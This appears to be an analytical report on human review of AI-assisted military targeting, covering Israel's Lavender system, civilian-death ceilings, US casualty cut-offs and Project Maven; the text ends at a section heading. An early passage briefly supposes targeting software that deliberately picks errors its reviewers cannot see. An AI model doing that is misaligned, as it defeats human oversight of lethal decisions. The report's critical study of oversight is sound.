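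Counting mistakes also fails when some rare errors are catastrophic, because it gives a wasted bomb the same weight as a strike on a full hospital. If a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, review with the best cut-off reduces the weighted total of errors from 200 to 119. If it is weighted 49 times as heavily, the weighting exactly offsets the rarity of faulty plans, and the best cut-off returns to 1. The reviewer then catches 84 per cent of faulty plans, but also refuses about 156 sound plans in every 1,000 plans reviewed or sends them back for more work.

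One software flaw can also put the same mistake into hundreds of plans, so an officer who recognises it once can stop all those plans. The calculation treats each plan separately, so it underestimates the value of that officer's review. It also assumes that errors are random, which would not be true of a system that deliberately chose errors its reviewers could not see.

The main purpose of approval may be to leave certain choices to a human, rather than to improve accuracy. Software that gets better at identifying warehouses still cannot settle whether a lawful strike is worth wrecking a ceasefire negotiation. People who believe a human should make such choices can accept that the software makes fewer mistakes and still insist on approval. But a commander who signs 1,000 plans without reading them has not made those choices, so this reason for keeping approval is also a reason to send the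 commander fewer plans and allow more time for each.

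## Israeli target approval in Gaza

The most detailed testimony about officers approving targets with almost no review comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. It centres on Lavender, software that reportedly rates people by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military denies the main claims. It agrees with those who testified that a human approved the strikes, but disputes their account of how much that person checked first.

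### Lavender and the Gospel

Lavender deals with people, while a second system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other fixed objects as targets. The Mediterranean research institute IEMed (2025) draws the same distinction, which affects what a reviewer can check. An analyst can compare satellite photographs if the Gospel detects a possible rocket launcher buried in a field. But no photograph will show whether a man with a high Lavender score belongs to Hamas, so the analyst has to study his calls, contacts and movements.

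*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, describes how the military approved targets before the war. Analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources before a senior officer and a military lawyer validated it. According to Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, analysts produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza this way, while the software produced 100 a day. When the stock of prepared targets ran low in 2023, the military used the Gospel to refill it.

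### From a score to a strike

The main source on the targeting software Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine published jointly with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with the software during the war.

By their account, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Dwoskin's sources said a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phones and addresses, or appeared in Hamas files.

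*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) identifies the technique as positive-unlabelled learning. The software receives examples of known militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unrecorded, then looks for people in the larger group who resemble the militants. Because this kind of training data includes no confirmed civilians, it cannot show how many civilians the software will flag. To estimate that number, someone has to check a sample of the results by hand.

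Everyone who scored above a chosen cut-off became a potential target. The list peaked at 37,000 names, though its length varied with the cut-off. If the suspect was junior, an officer checked that he was male. His name then went into tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, which sent an alert when he appeared to have come home. If the expected number of civilian deaths was within a preset limit, the air force could bomb the house, usually at night.

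In earlier wars, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that a person was a senior militant and find out where that person lived. That was possible when the list held a few dozen commanders. After 7 October the military decided to target every member of Hamas's armed wing, whatever their rank.

### The 20-second check

The figure of 20 seconds comes from one senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B. He said he spent about that long on each target, which was enough to tell a man's voice from a woman's, and handled dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human". Early in the war, he said, officers had checked whether the software had made mistakes, but they stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time.

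B.'s reviews were short mainly because the procedure required him to check only one thing. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes. If he did 60 in a ten-hour shift, he could have spent up to ten minutes on each. He presumably had other work, but the number of checks he describes did not by itself limit him to 20 seconds each.

B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Checking the target's sex will almost never catch this, because the person carrying the phone is also male. Ten more minutes would have helped only if B. had used them to find out who had the phone.

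Later accounts broadened the claim. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, published the same month, attributed 20-second reviews to several intelligence officers. By 2026, TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, a Turkish state broadcaster's account of newer +972 reporting, gave 20 seconds as the military's average. An average would require records from many reviewers, and TRT Haber cites none. The original testimony supports only the claim that one officer reviewed junior suspects this way during part of the war.

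### Where the 10 per cent comes from

The officers told +972 Magazine that intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, because of that result, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence for each name.

The checkers therefore considered the other 10 per cent of the selected people wrongly identified. TRT Haber applies that rate to the whole list and gets about 3,700 people. That may be a reasonable first guess at how many names were wrong, but it is not a count of wrongful deaths.

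Sampling error is the smallest problem with the check. If the sample held 300 people, the usual margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that the list changed afterwards. B. said that when commanders wanted more targets, they lowered the cut-off, and Lavender then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. The error rate was probably higher at the lower cut-off than in the sample.

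The result also depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation. One officer asked whether the term covered people who had left Hamas, or who helped it without pay. Another, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

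The error rate for names does not give the number of deaths. The officers did not say how many of the 37,000 people the air force attacked, and a strike on a correctly identified militant could still kill his family or miss him. A soldier quoted in *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) recalled a strike on the home of a man who had gone out and left his phone behind. The soldier said the man's two young daughters were inside and both died. If the man had been correctly identified, the 10 per cent error rate would not include this strike.

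### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this description of both the software and the review. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that links existing intelligence about people in armed groups. The military last updated that account in October 2026. It differs from the officers' testimony at almost every step:

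| Step | Officers' account of junior suspects | IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender's output | Scores, and a list of people to attack | Linked intelligence, which is not a list of people eligible for attack |
| Identifying the target | An officer adopts the software's choice after checking that the person is male | A trained analyst independently examines the evidence |
| Second check of identity | None | An authorised intelligence officer approves the analyst's finding |
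| Expected civilian harm | One limit applied to all junior suspects | A separate assessment for each strike |

Under the IDF's rules, an operational commander then decides whether to strike, after hearing from specialists in other fields. The Gospel can flag a building for an analyst to examine, but that flag cannot be the only basis for making the building a target. The IDF says both tools reduce mistakes by giving analysts quicker access to relevant information.

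These detailed rules would make approval meaningful if staff followed them. However, the officers say staff did not follow such rules in the first weeks of the war, and the IDF has answered mostly by describing what the rules require. Its account does not include review times or the number of targets analysts rejected.

In 2024, the IDF told the Guardian that it used no AI system that tried to predict whether a person was a terrorist. But +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that humans made the final decisions. He may not have been describing Lavender, but the system he described makes the kind of prediction that the IDF said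 its systems do not make.

### The Washington Post's investigation

Dwoskin obtained documents and interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Early in the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. Many of its analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel. Vetting took from three minutes to five hours.

This is much longer than 20 seconds, but Dwoskin also found that the checks had weakened. The military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and two people said it cut the requirement to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction at all. Another person said that at times staff had to confirm only that the target was male. That person thought halving the work was acceptable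 in wartime, but said "then they sometimes cut all the work".

The staffing figure allows a rough estimate of how much review was possible. If 100 of the 300 soldiers were reviewing at any one time, they could have spent ten minutes on each of 37,000 names in about 62 hours. Spending five hours on each would have taken 77 days. The true capacity was lower, because the centre also handled buildings and the list kept changing. Even so, it seems to have had enough staff to check every name briefly, though not to investigate each one fully.

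Kahn and colleagues call the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect" in a footnote to their West Point study, citing Dwoskin. They say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Dwoskin's reporting shows that reviews lasting seconds were not the general practice, but it also supports B.'s account of the male-only check, so the footnote goes further than its source. The two investigations are consistent if most recommendations received some analysis and some junior suspects received almost none.

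### Attempts to reconcile the accounts

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott suggests that the IDF describes how the software and procedures should work, while the officers describe what happened under the pressure of the first weeks. Elliott also notes that the IDF's reply to the Guardian did not explicitly deny the 20-second review. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reaches a similar view. Its author first argued that the Gospel played a limited role in targeting, but judged after the reports on Lavender that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

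Elliott also argues that proper legal review was implausible. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that about ten lawyers were on duty for targeting. At that rate, each lawyer would have had nearly 17 minutes per target, which is short but not absurd. At two targets a minute, the peak rate that the historian Adam Raz calculated for Dwoskin, each would have had five minutes per target. Some of the early targets were probably known sites that lawyers had already reviewed, so the strike rate alone does not prove that anyone skipped a review.

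Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that armed forces do not need a lawyer to examine every file. He also distrusts reports based on unnamed sources. He had taken part in thousands of target reviews, most recently in Afghanistan, and said his concerns had several times prevented a strike that would have killed civilians. However, he said the war in Afghanistan was not remotely comparable in scale to the one in Gaza.

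It is also unclear how long the weakest checks lasted. The officers said the army allowed automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But one of them, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another said the whole list went into the tracking software a few weeks later, when ground forces entered Gaza. Different units may have started and stopped at different times, or some officers may have misremembered.

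### New testimony in 2026

More witnesses spoke in the 2026 documentary *NAZA* (a Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage), by Abraham and Rachel Szor. According to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), 24 soldiers and intelligence staff speak anonymously in the film, and some describe AI systems that gathered intelligence, much of it faulty.

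The film contains less new evidence about AI than the number of witnesses suggests. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the witnesses discuss many subjects, including ground troops burning homes. It also criticises the film for presenting testimony without independent verification and for not asking the IDF to respond before its release. The film-makers say they checked the testimony against classified documents and interviewed more than 100 people. Much of the material comes from Abraham's earlier articles, so the film is not a fully independent confirmation of them.

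*Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military denies letting AI select targets or ignoring the results of strikes. The military also says that intelligence staff often saw only the early stages of planning and could mistake a preliminary estimate for a final decision. This is a fair objection to testimony from someone like B., who may not have known what happened to a target after he passed it on. But the film-makers say their witnesses include people who took part in final authorisations.

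Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises interviews with other veterans that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published in October 2026. One veteran said that reservists who had never served in intelligence joined the Targeting Directorate and searched for minor targets, including people who had displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. If so, some reviewers lacked the skill to judge a nomination, no matter how much time they had.

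### How often officers refused

None of these accounts gives an approval rate. The 90 per cent from the sample is how often the checkers agreed with Lavender when they were testing it, not authorising strikes. Elliott reports that Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, said lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected targets the software had proposed, but he gave no number.

Under the procedure B. described, the approval rate for identity would equal the share of men on the list. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and ten of those belong to women. The officer would refuse those ten and approve the other 99 per cent of the list, including 90 wrong names.

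Officers did call off strikes when expected civilian deaths exceeded the army's limit. B. told +972 Magazine that when the army lowered this limit, staff often could not bomb a house while the whole family was home. Another officer said that when an attack was called off, they moved on to the next target. An overall approval rate would count these cancelled strikes as refusals, although nobody had questioned whether the target was a militant.

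### Whether officers could refuse

Formally, the analyst, the second intelligence officer and the commander could each stop a target. The officers who used Lavender said that, for junior suspects, the army essentially told them to treat Lavender's choice as an order. If so, they accepted wrong names because they were following instructions, which is not automation bias in the usual sense.

Some agreed with the procedure. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought it worth an officer's time to verify senior commanders but not junior militants. B. also recalled superiors shouting at staff to bring new targets. Adding people to the tracking system seems to have been easy. One officer said he added about 1,200 new targets on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

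Senior commanders often had less information about a recommendation than the analysts below them. Dwoskin reports that an analyst could open the data behind a prediction, while the commanders who received the reports did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. Two former leaders said the emphasis on technology had also weakened a tradition that let junior analysts take concerns directly to senior commanders.

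A strike on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023, in which Lavender had no reported role, shows the limits of senior review. The chief of staff had the rank to refuse the strike, but the casualty estimate he received was far too low. Veterans quoted by Common Dreams said that staff knew a Hamas commander was in a tunnel beneath several occupied buildings, but not which building he was under. They estimated that roughly 100 people would be killed or wounded and referred the decision to the chief of staff. The strike went ahead, and one of the veterans said they later realised that about 250 people had died.

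## Approving categories of targets in advance

According to the officers, the Israeli army made most of the important decisions about a junior suspect before anyone like B. saw his name, when it chose a cut-off for the Lavender score and a limit on civilian deaths. This is category-level pre-approval, which means authorising in advance every target or strike that meets stated conditions.

A typical pre-approval works like a rule. Staff may strike if:

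- the target's score is at or above a cut-off,
- the expected number of civilian deaths is at or below a ceiling, and
- the place and time fall inside a permitted area and period.

Whoever sets these numbers decides many cases at once, usually without seeing any of them. The officer who later signs for a particular strike confirms that it meets the conditions, which a clerk or a simple program could also do. This check can prevent strikes that break a condition, but a strike that meets every condition can still be wrong, and the officer will stop it only if they have the time and freedom to look for other reasons to refuse.

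### Moving the cut-off

Suppose software scores everyone in a district out of 100, with 400 people scoring 90 or more and another 400 scoring between 80 and 89. The staff don't know that 24 people in the higher group and 96 in the lower group are not fighters.

Staff also estimate how many civilians a night strike on each person's home would kill. In each group, the estimate is five or fewer for 200 homes (three on average), between six and 20 for 150 homes (12 on average), and above 20 for the other 50. The wrong names are spread evenly across these homes.

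| Score cut-off | Ceiling on civilian deaths per strike | Permitted targets | Targets who are not fighters | Expected deaths of other civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 200 | 12 | 600 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 90 | 20 | 350 | 21 | 2,400 |
| 80 | 20 | 700 | 105 | 4,800 |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 doubles the number of targets and increases the number of people wrongly listed fivefold, because people with lower scores are less likely to be fighters. A man with a score of 84 becomes a target even though the evidence about him is the same and no officer has changed their mind about him.

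If the commander also raises the ceiling from five to 20, the force may strike 3.5 times as many people as at the start and expects to kill eight times as many other civilians. An inspector who checked all 700 signatures would find that every strike met the conditions.

B. told +972 Magazine that officers in Gaza lowered the Lavender cut-off in this way on days when they had no targets.

### The reported Israeli ceilings

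One of +972 Magazine's sources said the army let officers kill up to 20 civilians for each junior operative in the first weeks of the war, and another said up to 15. B. said the limit dropped from 15 to five after a week, then rose again. A., an officer in a target operations room, said the limit was 20 for most of the time he served, and officers needed no special permission to use it. The accounts may differ because the witnesses served in different units or at different times. The sources said that in the past the army had not authorised any civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants.

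On several occasions, the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander. One source said it authorised about 300 for the strike on Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, on 17 October 2023. Another said the number allowed depended on whether the target was a brigade or battalion commander.

McKernan and Davies (2024), in *‘The machine did it coldly’*, also reported that Israeli officials had permitted large numbers of civilian deaths. Their Guardian article was not separate confirmation, since +972 Magazine had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

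Better support came in December 2024 from a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, though some of them may also have spoken to +972 Magazine. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) summarises the investigation as finding that, immediately after the Hamas attack, the military gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians might die. According to GDN Online, the order let officers attack ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, not only when the fighters were alone outside.

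The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, Country News reports, but said its methods consistently "adhere to the rules of law". It had already denied approving strikes by category, saying in a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) that its assessments of individual strikes "are not made categorically".

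The military therefore accepts that the rules changed. The dispute is about whether officers still weighed each strike that fell below the limit of 20. If they did, the limit only determined when a mid-ranking officer had to ask a superior. The sources say they did not, which would mean that falling below the limit was enough for approval. Both could have happened in different units, and no published record shows how often each did.

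Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* says the New York Times used Airwars data on 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people to show the effect of the looser rules. The data show that very deadly strikes were common, but not how many deaths staff had expected. B. said that in the first week they did not really count the people in each house.

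A ceiling for each strike also doesn't limit the total. If the army had carried out one strike for each of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list at its peak, a ceiling of 15 deaths per strike would have allowed 555,000 deaths, about a quarter of Gaza's population. Nobody has suggested that the army planned this, and nothing close to it happened.

### American casualty cut-offs

The United States used a similar number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If staff expected a strike to kill more civilians than this value, the commander had to ask someone more senior for approval. In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, a former military lawyer said the value was a way to decide "who can approve the attack", not whether the attack could happen.

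In an interview with the trade publication Defense Daily, Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, traced the idea to 7 October 2001, when a drone crew found Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, with four people near him. Officers believed the four were bodyguards, but a lawyer at Central Command said nobody could prove it and stopped the strike. Several months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten said the main purpose was to answer lawyers and others who questioned a commander's decisions.

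The values were classified, and the published ones come from officials' accounts and leaked documents. Military Times (2016) interviewed six defence officials about the war against Islamic State (ISIS).

| War | Reported value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily; BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq, surge from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, surge | 9, or as low as 1 | Military Times; BuzzFeed News |
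| ISIS, to late 2016 | Zero for most targets | Defense Daily |
| ISIS, from late 2015 | Up to 10 in several areas | Military Times |

The two figures for Afghanistan may both be right, since separate missions in the same war could have different values.

Users did not always treat the value as a reason to ask a superior. An intelligence official told BuzzFeed News that when someone asked a drone team how it decided when there were too many civilians to risk a strike, a soldier replied, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot." This is one second-hand remark, but it shows how soldiers can use a rule about who decides on a strike to decide whether to strike.

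Asking a superior did not necessarily add a second judgement either. Gersten, a deputy commander in the war against ISIS, sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, to request a value of about 15. He said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best. Gersten approved of this because he thought the officer closest to the operation should judge it. Having to wake a four-star general may also have deterred weak requests. But in those cases Gersten effectively made the decisions that Austin formally approved.

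The cut-off could limit civilian deaths only if staff estimated them accurately. In March 2015, when the cut-off was zero, an American strike on a checkpoint in Hatra, Iraq, probably killed four civilians, including a child. Two years later in Mosul, a strike on two snipers set off explosives that ISIS had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and would have refused if he had.

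The Pentagon dropped the values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had not found them "either effective or useful".

### Signature strikes and automatic defences

A pre-approved category can also describe behaviour. In a signature strike, a force attacks unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern it associates with militants. The United States used such strikes in its drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen. The official who approves the pattern makes the main decision, and the staff watching the video decide only whether the people they see fit it.

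The danger of approving a category in advance depends on how many civilians fit its description. Few civilians fit "armed men firing at our patrol," but "armed men loading a truck" could describe shopkeepers or a wedding party in a region where many men carry guns.

A Lavender score resembles a signature made from many details, such as phone changes and group chats. An official can read a written signature and object that farmers also fit it, but Human Rights Watch (2024) argues that Lavender's criteria come from an algorithm and are technically impossible to scrutinise. An approver who cannot read the criteria can still test a sample of the results, and needs to do so much more often than one who can read them.

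Automatic defences are the most widely accepted use of pre-approval. Some warships carry guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile once the crew turns on automatic mode. A missile skimming the sea may leave the crew only seconds to respond, which is often too little time for a person to approve each shot. The crew therefore decides beforehand when to turn on the mode and what kinds of movement count as a threat. War on the Rocks calls this range of permitted action a "narrow envelope".

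Approving a category of targets in advance works best when few harmless objects move like the threat. Few civilian objects fly just above the waves towards a warship at the speed of a missile. The crew can also see what is near the ship and turn off the automatic mode. The Patriot batteries of 2003 operated in much worse conditions because nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

The success of ships' guns is poor evidence for approving people by category. Civilians can behave much like militants, a list of suspected militants may stay in use for months, and staff usually have more than a few seconds to decide.

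### The case for advance approval

Commanders have always given permission in advance. A general who orders a division to hold a bridge cannot approve every shot, so the order and the rules of engagement set out what the soldiers may attack.

Pre-approval can also make responsibility clearer. BuzzFeed News reports that the president and the defence secretary approved the American cut-off values, and anyone with access to the order could see who had accepted what risk. If officers each apply their own standard, no single person has decided how many civilian deaths are acceptable, and families in the same situation may face different risks depending on which officer is on duty.

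Some advocates for civilians wanted the Pentagon to keep a number for this reason. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that setting one forces a discussion about acceptable casualties before a campaign begins. Chris Woods of Airwars said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians, although commanders may also choose low values for wars they are already fighting cautiously.

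Others thought strict limits could backfire. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a value of zero prolonged the war against ISIS and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. A former senior military official told BuzzFeed News that if militants know the United States will not strike near civilians, they will never travel without a woman and a child in the car. That is a good reason to keep the number secret from the enemy, but not from auditors and legislators with security clearance.

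### How delegation becomes hidden

Advance approval becomes hidden delegation when the person who signs does not know what the system will put in the category, because the people who labelled the training data have then decided whom the order covers. A general may approve strikes on "Hamas operatives" and imagine men with rifles. If the software's developers used the term loosely when they chose the training data, as one of +972 Magazine's sources said they did, the list will also include civil defence workers.

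The category can also change after approval. If a technician retrains the model, a man who scored 84 may now score 91, above the written cut-off of 90, although he has done nothing new and the rule is the same. New data can have the same effect, as can old data when people move. Human Rights Watch found files that the Israeli military had apparently published online by mistake, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. It could not confirm how the military used them. If staff relied on them to estimate civilian deaths after families had fled, the estimates would be too high in the districts people had left and too low in those they had gone to. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the New York Times found that the military used contested methods to assess the risk to civilians.

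Changes to who may approve targets and which targets they may approve can add to each other, though each might look modest to the official who makes it. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said the Trump administration had both lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Lower-ranking officers would then be deciding whether to use lethal force against more kinds of people.

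Delegated authority can expand unnoticed if nobody reviews the totals. The officer who added about 1,200 names to the Israeli tracking system in one day said that in retrospect this was a serious decision, and that such decisions "were not made at high levels". He did not mention breaking any rule. A superior who saw a daily count of new names could have asked him why it had jumped.

American practice had a similar gap. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who now advises the civilian protection group PAX, told Defense Daily that the military never compared expected deaths with actual ones. The Pentagon replied that statistics on a single estimation tool were generally not practical. But Larry Lewis, who helped write a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said the military needed those statistics because predictions and outcomes differed.

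Even a published count of civilian deaths may leave out a whole category of strikes. The Pentagon acknowledged more than 150 civilian deaths from its operations in 2025, but CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the count excluded any deaths from its airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

### What a sound approval would specify

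A commander who approves a category of targets should be able to say what the category includes, when the approval ends, how much total force it permits, and what would cancel it.

A rule that approves a category of targets in advance should specify the kind of target, the evidence required, the area, and the exact software version and settings. The commander should also see a random sample of the cases the rule would permit, including some just above the cut-off, where mistakes are most likely. If the sample includes an ambulance driver, the commander can narrow the rule before anyone uses it.

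The approval should expire before conditions change much. The officials who spoke to Military Times described areas as small as a city block where permission to strike could last only hours. A short limit only helps if renewal involves a real review, because renewing the same order every morning without checking the previous day's results has the same effect as approving it once with no time limit.

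A volume limit should apply to the whole approval as well as to each strike. In the invented district, the commander might allow 20 strikes or 60 expected civilian deaths, whichever comes first. With a cut-off of 90 and a ceiling of five, an average strike kills three civilians, so staff would reach both limits at the same time. If someone loosened the rule to a cut-off of 80 and a ceiling of 20, the average would rise to about seven, and staff would have to stop and explain themselves after about nine strikes. For a ship's guns, the equivalent might be a time limit on the automatic mode, since a cap on shots could leave the crew defenceless during an attack.

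The order should also list the conditions that suspend it and the people who may suspend it. Retraining the model, changing the cut-off, or evidence that strikes are killing more people than staff expected should suspend it automatically. Regular sampling can catch other problems. Suppose analysts thoroughly check 50 randomly chosen names and suspend the list if more than five are wrong. In the invented district, that test would stop the list with the cut-off of 80 about four times in five, and the list with the cut-off of 90 less than one time in ten. The analysts must be able to recognise a wrong name and must have the authority to suspend the list while the commander is asleep.

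## American AI-assisted targeting from Somalia to the Iran war of 2026

American forces have used AI to help find targets since 2017, but no American officer appears to have publicly described approving AI-assisted strikes in the detail that B. gave about Gaza. The public evidence is mostly software demonstrations, official strike counts, casualty records kept by outside groups, and leaks from the investigation of one disastrous strike.

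### From a yellow box to a strike

Project Maven began as a Pentagon effort to use software to search drone video. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for it, now covers most of the steps from finding a target to attacking it. CSIS reports that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

The Pentagon's public demonstrations show roughly how a strike moves through the system. Suppose a drone films a truck that may be a missile launcher. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around the truck on the user's screen. The user can confirm the label, select the truck as a possible target and move it into what Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. The software then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The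 user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through drones or other sensors. Stanley said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

People act at several points in this sequence, but some of their actions matter much more than others. Someone who confirms the label has checked that the box contains a launcher and not a water tanker, but has not decided whether attacking it is lawful or worth the risk to people nearby. An official who says that humans validate Maven's output could mean either the identification or the judgment about the attack.

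The demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, do not include a lawyer, a validation board or an estimate of civilian deaths. Those steps may well happen elsewhere, and a demonstration of speed could reasonably omit them. The screen can also show where civilians are. But ranking options by time, distance and fuel reflects only how easily a force can strike, so the top-ranked option is not necessarily the one that endangers the fewest people. CSIS says the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it cites no comparison of error rates before and after its introduction.

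### What the language models add

Since late 2024, Maven has also used large language models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out over limits on Claude's use. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, said the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the Pentagon's mapping agency credited the models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from object recognition, but neither figure measures how often the faster decisions were right.

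*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can ask the system for a list of a certain kind of target, such as radar stations or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Strategic importance is a matter of judgement and can't be measured as distance can, so a commander who accepts the ranking also accepts the software's assessment of what matters in the war.

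Officials have said very little about what the models did in particular strikes. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas cites sources familiar with American operations who told CNN that tools such as Claude had sifted data to flag possible targets in Iran. Outsiders cannot tell whether a language model proposed the target of any given strike, moved it up a list, summarised its folder or played no part. These uses would call for different checks. If the model wrote the summary, for example, the approver would need to know what it left out.

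### Somalia before and after Maven

The earliest evidence on whether Maven changed civilian harm comes from Somalia. In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi compares American strikes there before and after the software arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results:

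| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The third row follows from the first two and shows that most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes account for about 19.

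The rise in harm per strike is weak evidence. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so chance could easily produce the difference in the last row. The number of strikes clearly rose, and finding more targets was one of Maven's purposes. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened the rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes or deaths without AI.

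Later strike counts suggest that policy mattered a great deal. The United States carried out 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019, then 51 in all four years of Joe Biden's presidency, according to Common Dreams. After Trump returned to office and loosened the rules again, it carried out 124 in 2025, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*. If Maven had been the main cause of the earlier rise, strikes should not have fallen so far once the software was in place. Maven may still have helped find the extra targets when the rules allowed more strikes, and it is unclear whether forces in Somalia used it throughout.

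The casualty counts are uncertain too. The analysis gives at least 104 civilian deaths over four years, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007. That range covers only strikes that the United States declared or probably carried out, so the four-year figure presumably includes some strikes less clearly linked to the United States. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command in 2020 acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids.

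Shabibi is right that nothing in this record supports the claim that AI reduced civilian harm. The headline of the version published by The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), is accurate but could easily lead readers to think that AI caused the rise. To isolate Maven's effect, a researcher would need to compare strikes made with and without it in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon keeps that information classified. Bot Mutiny quotes the article's admission that establishing AI's role from a large enough sample is "nigh impossible".

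### A vehicle near Barisha

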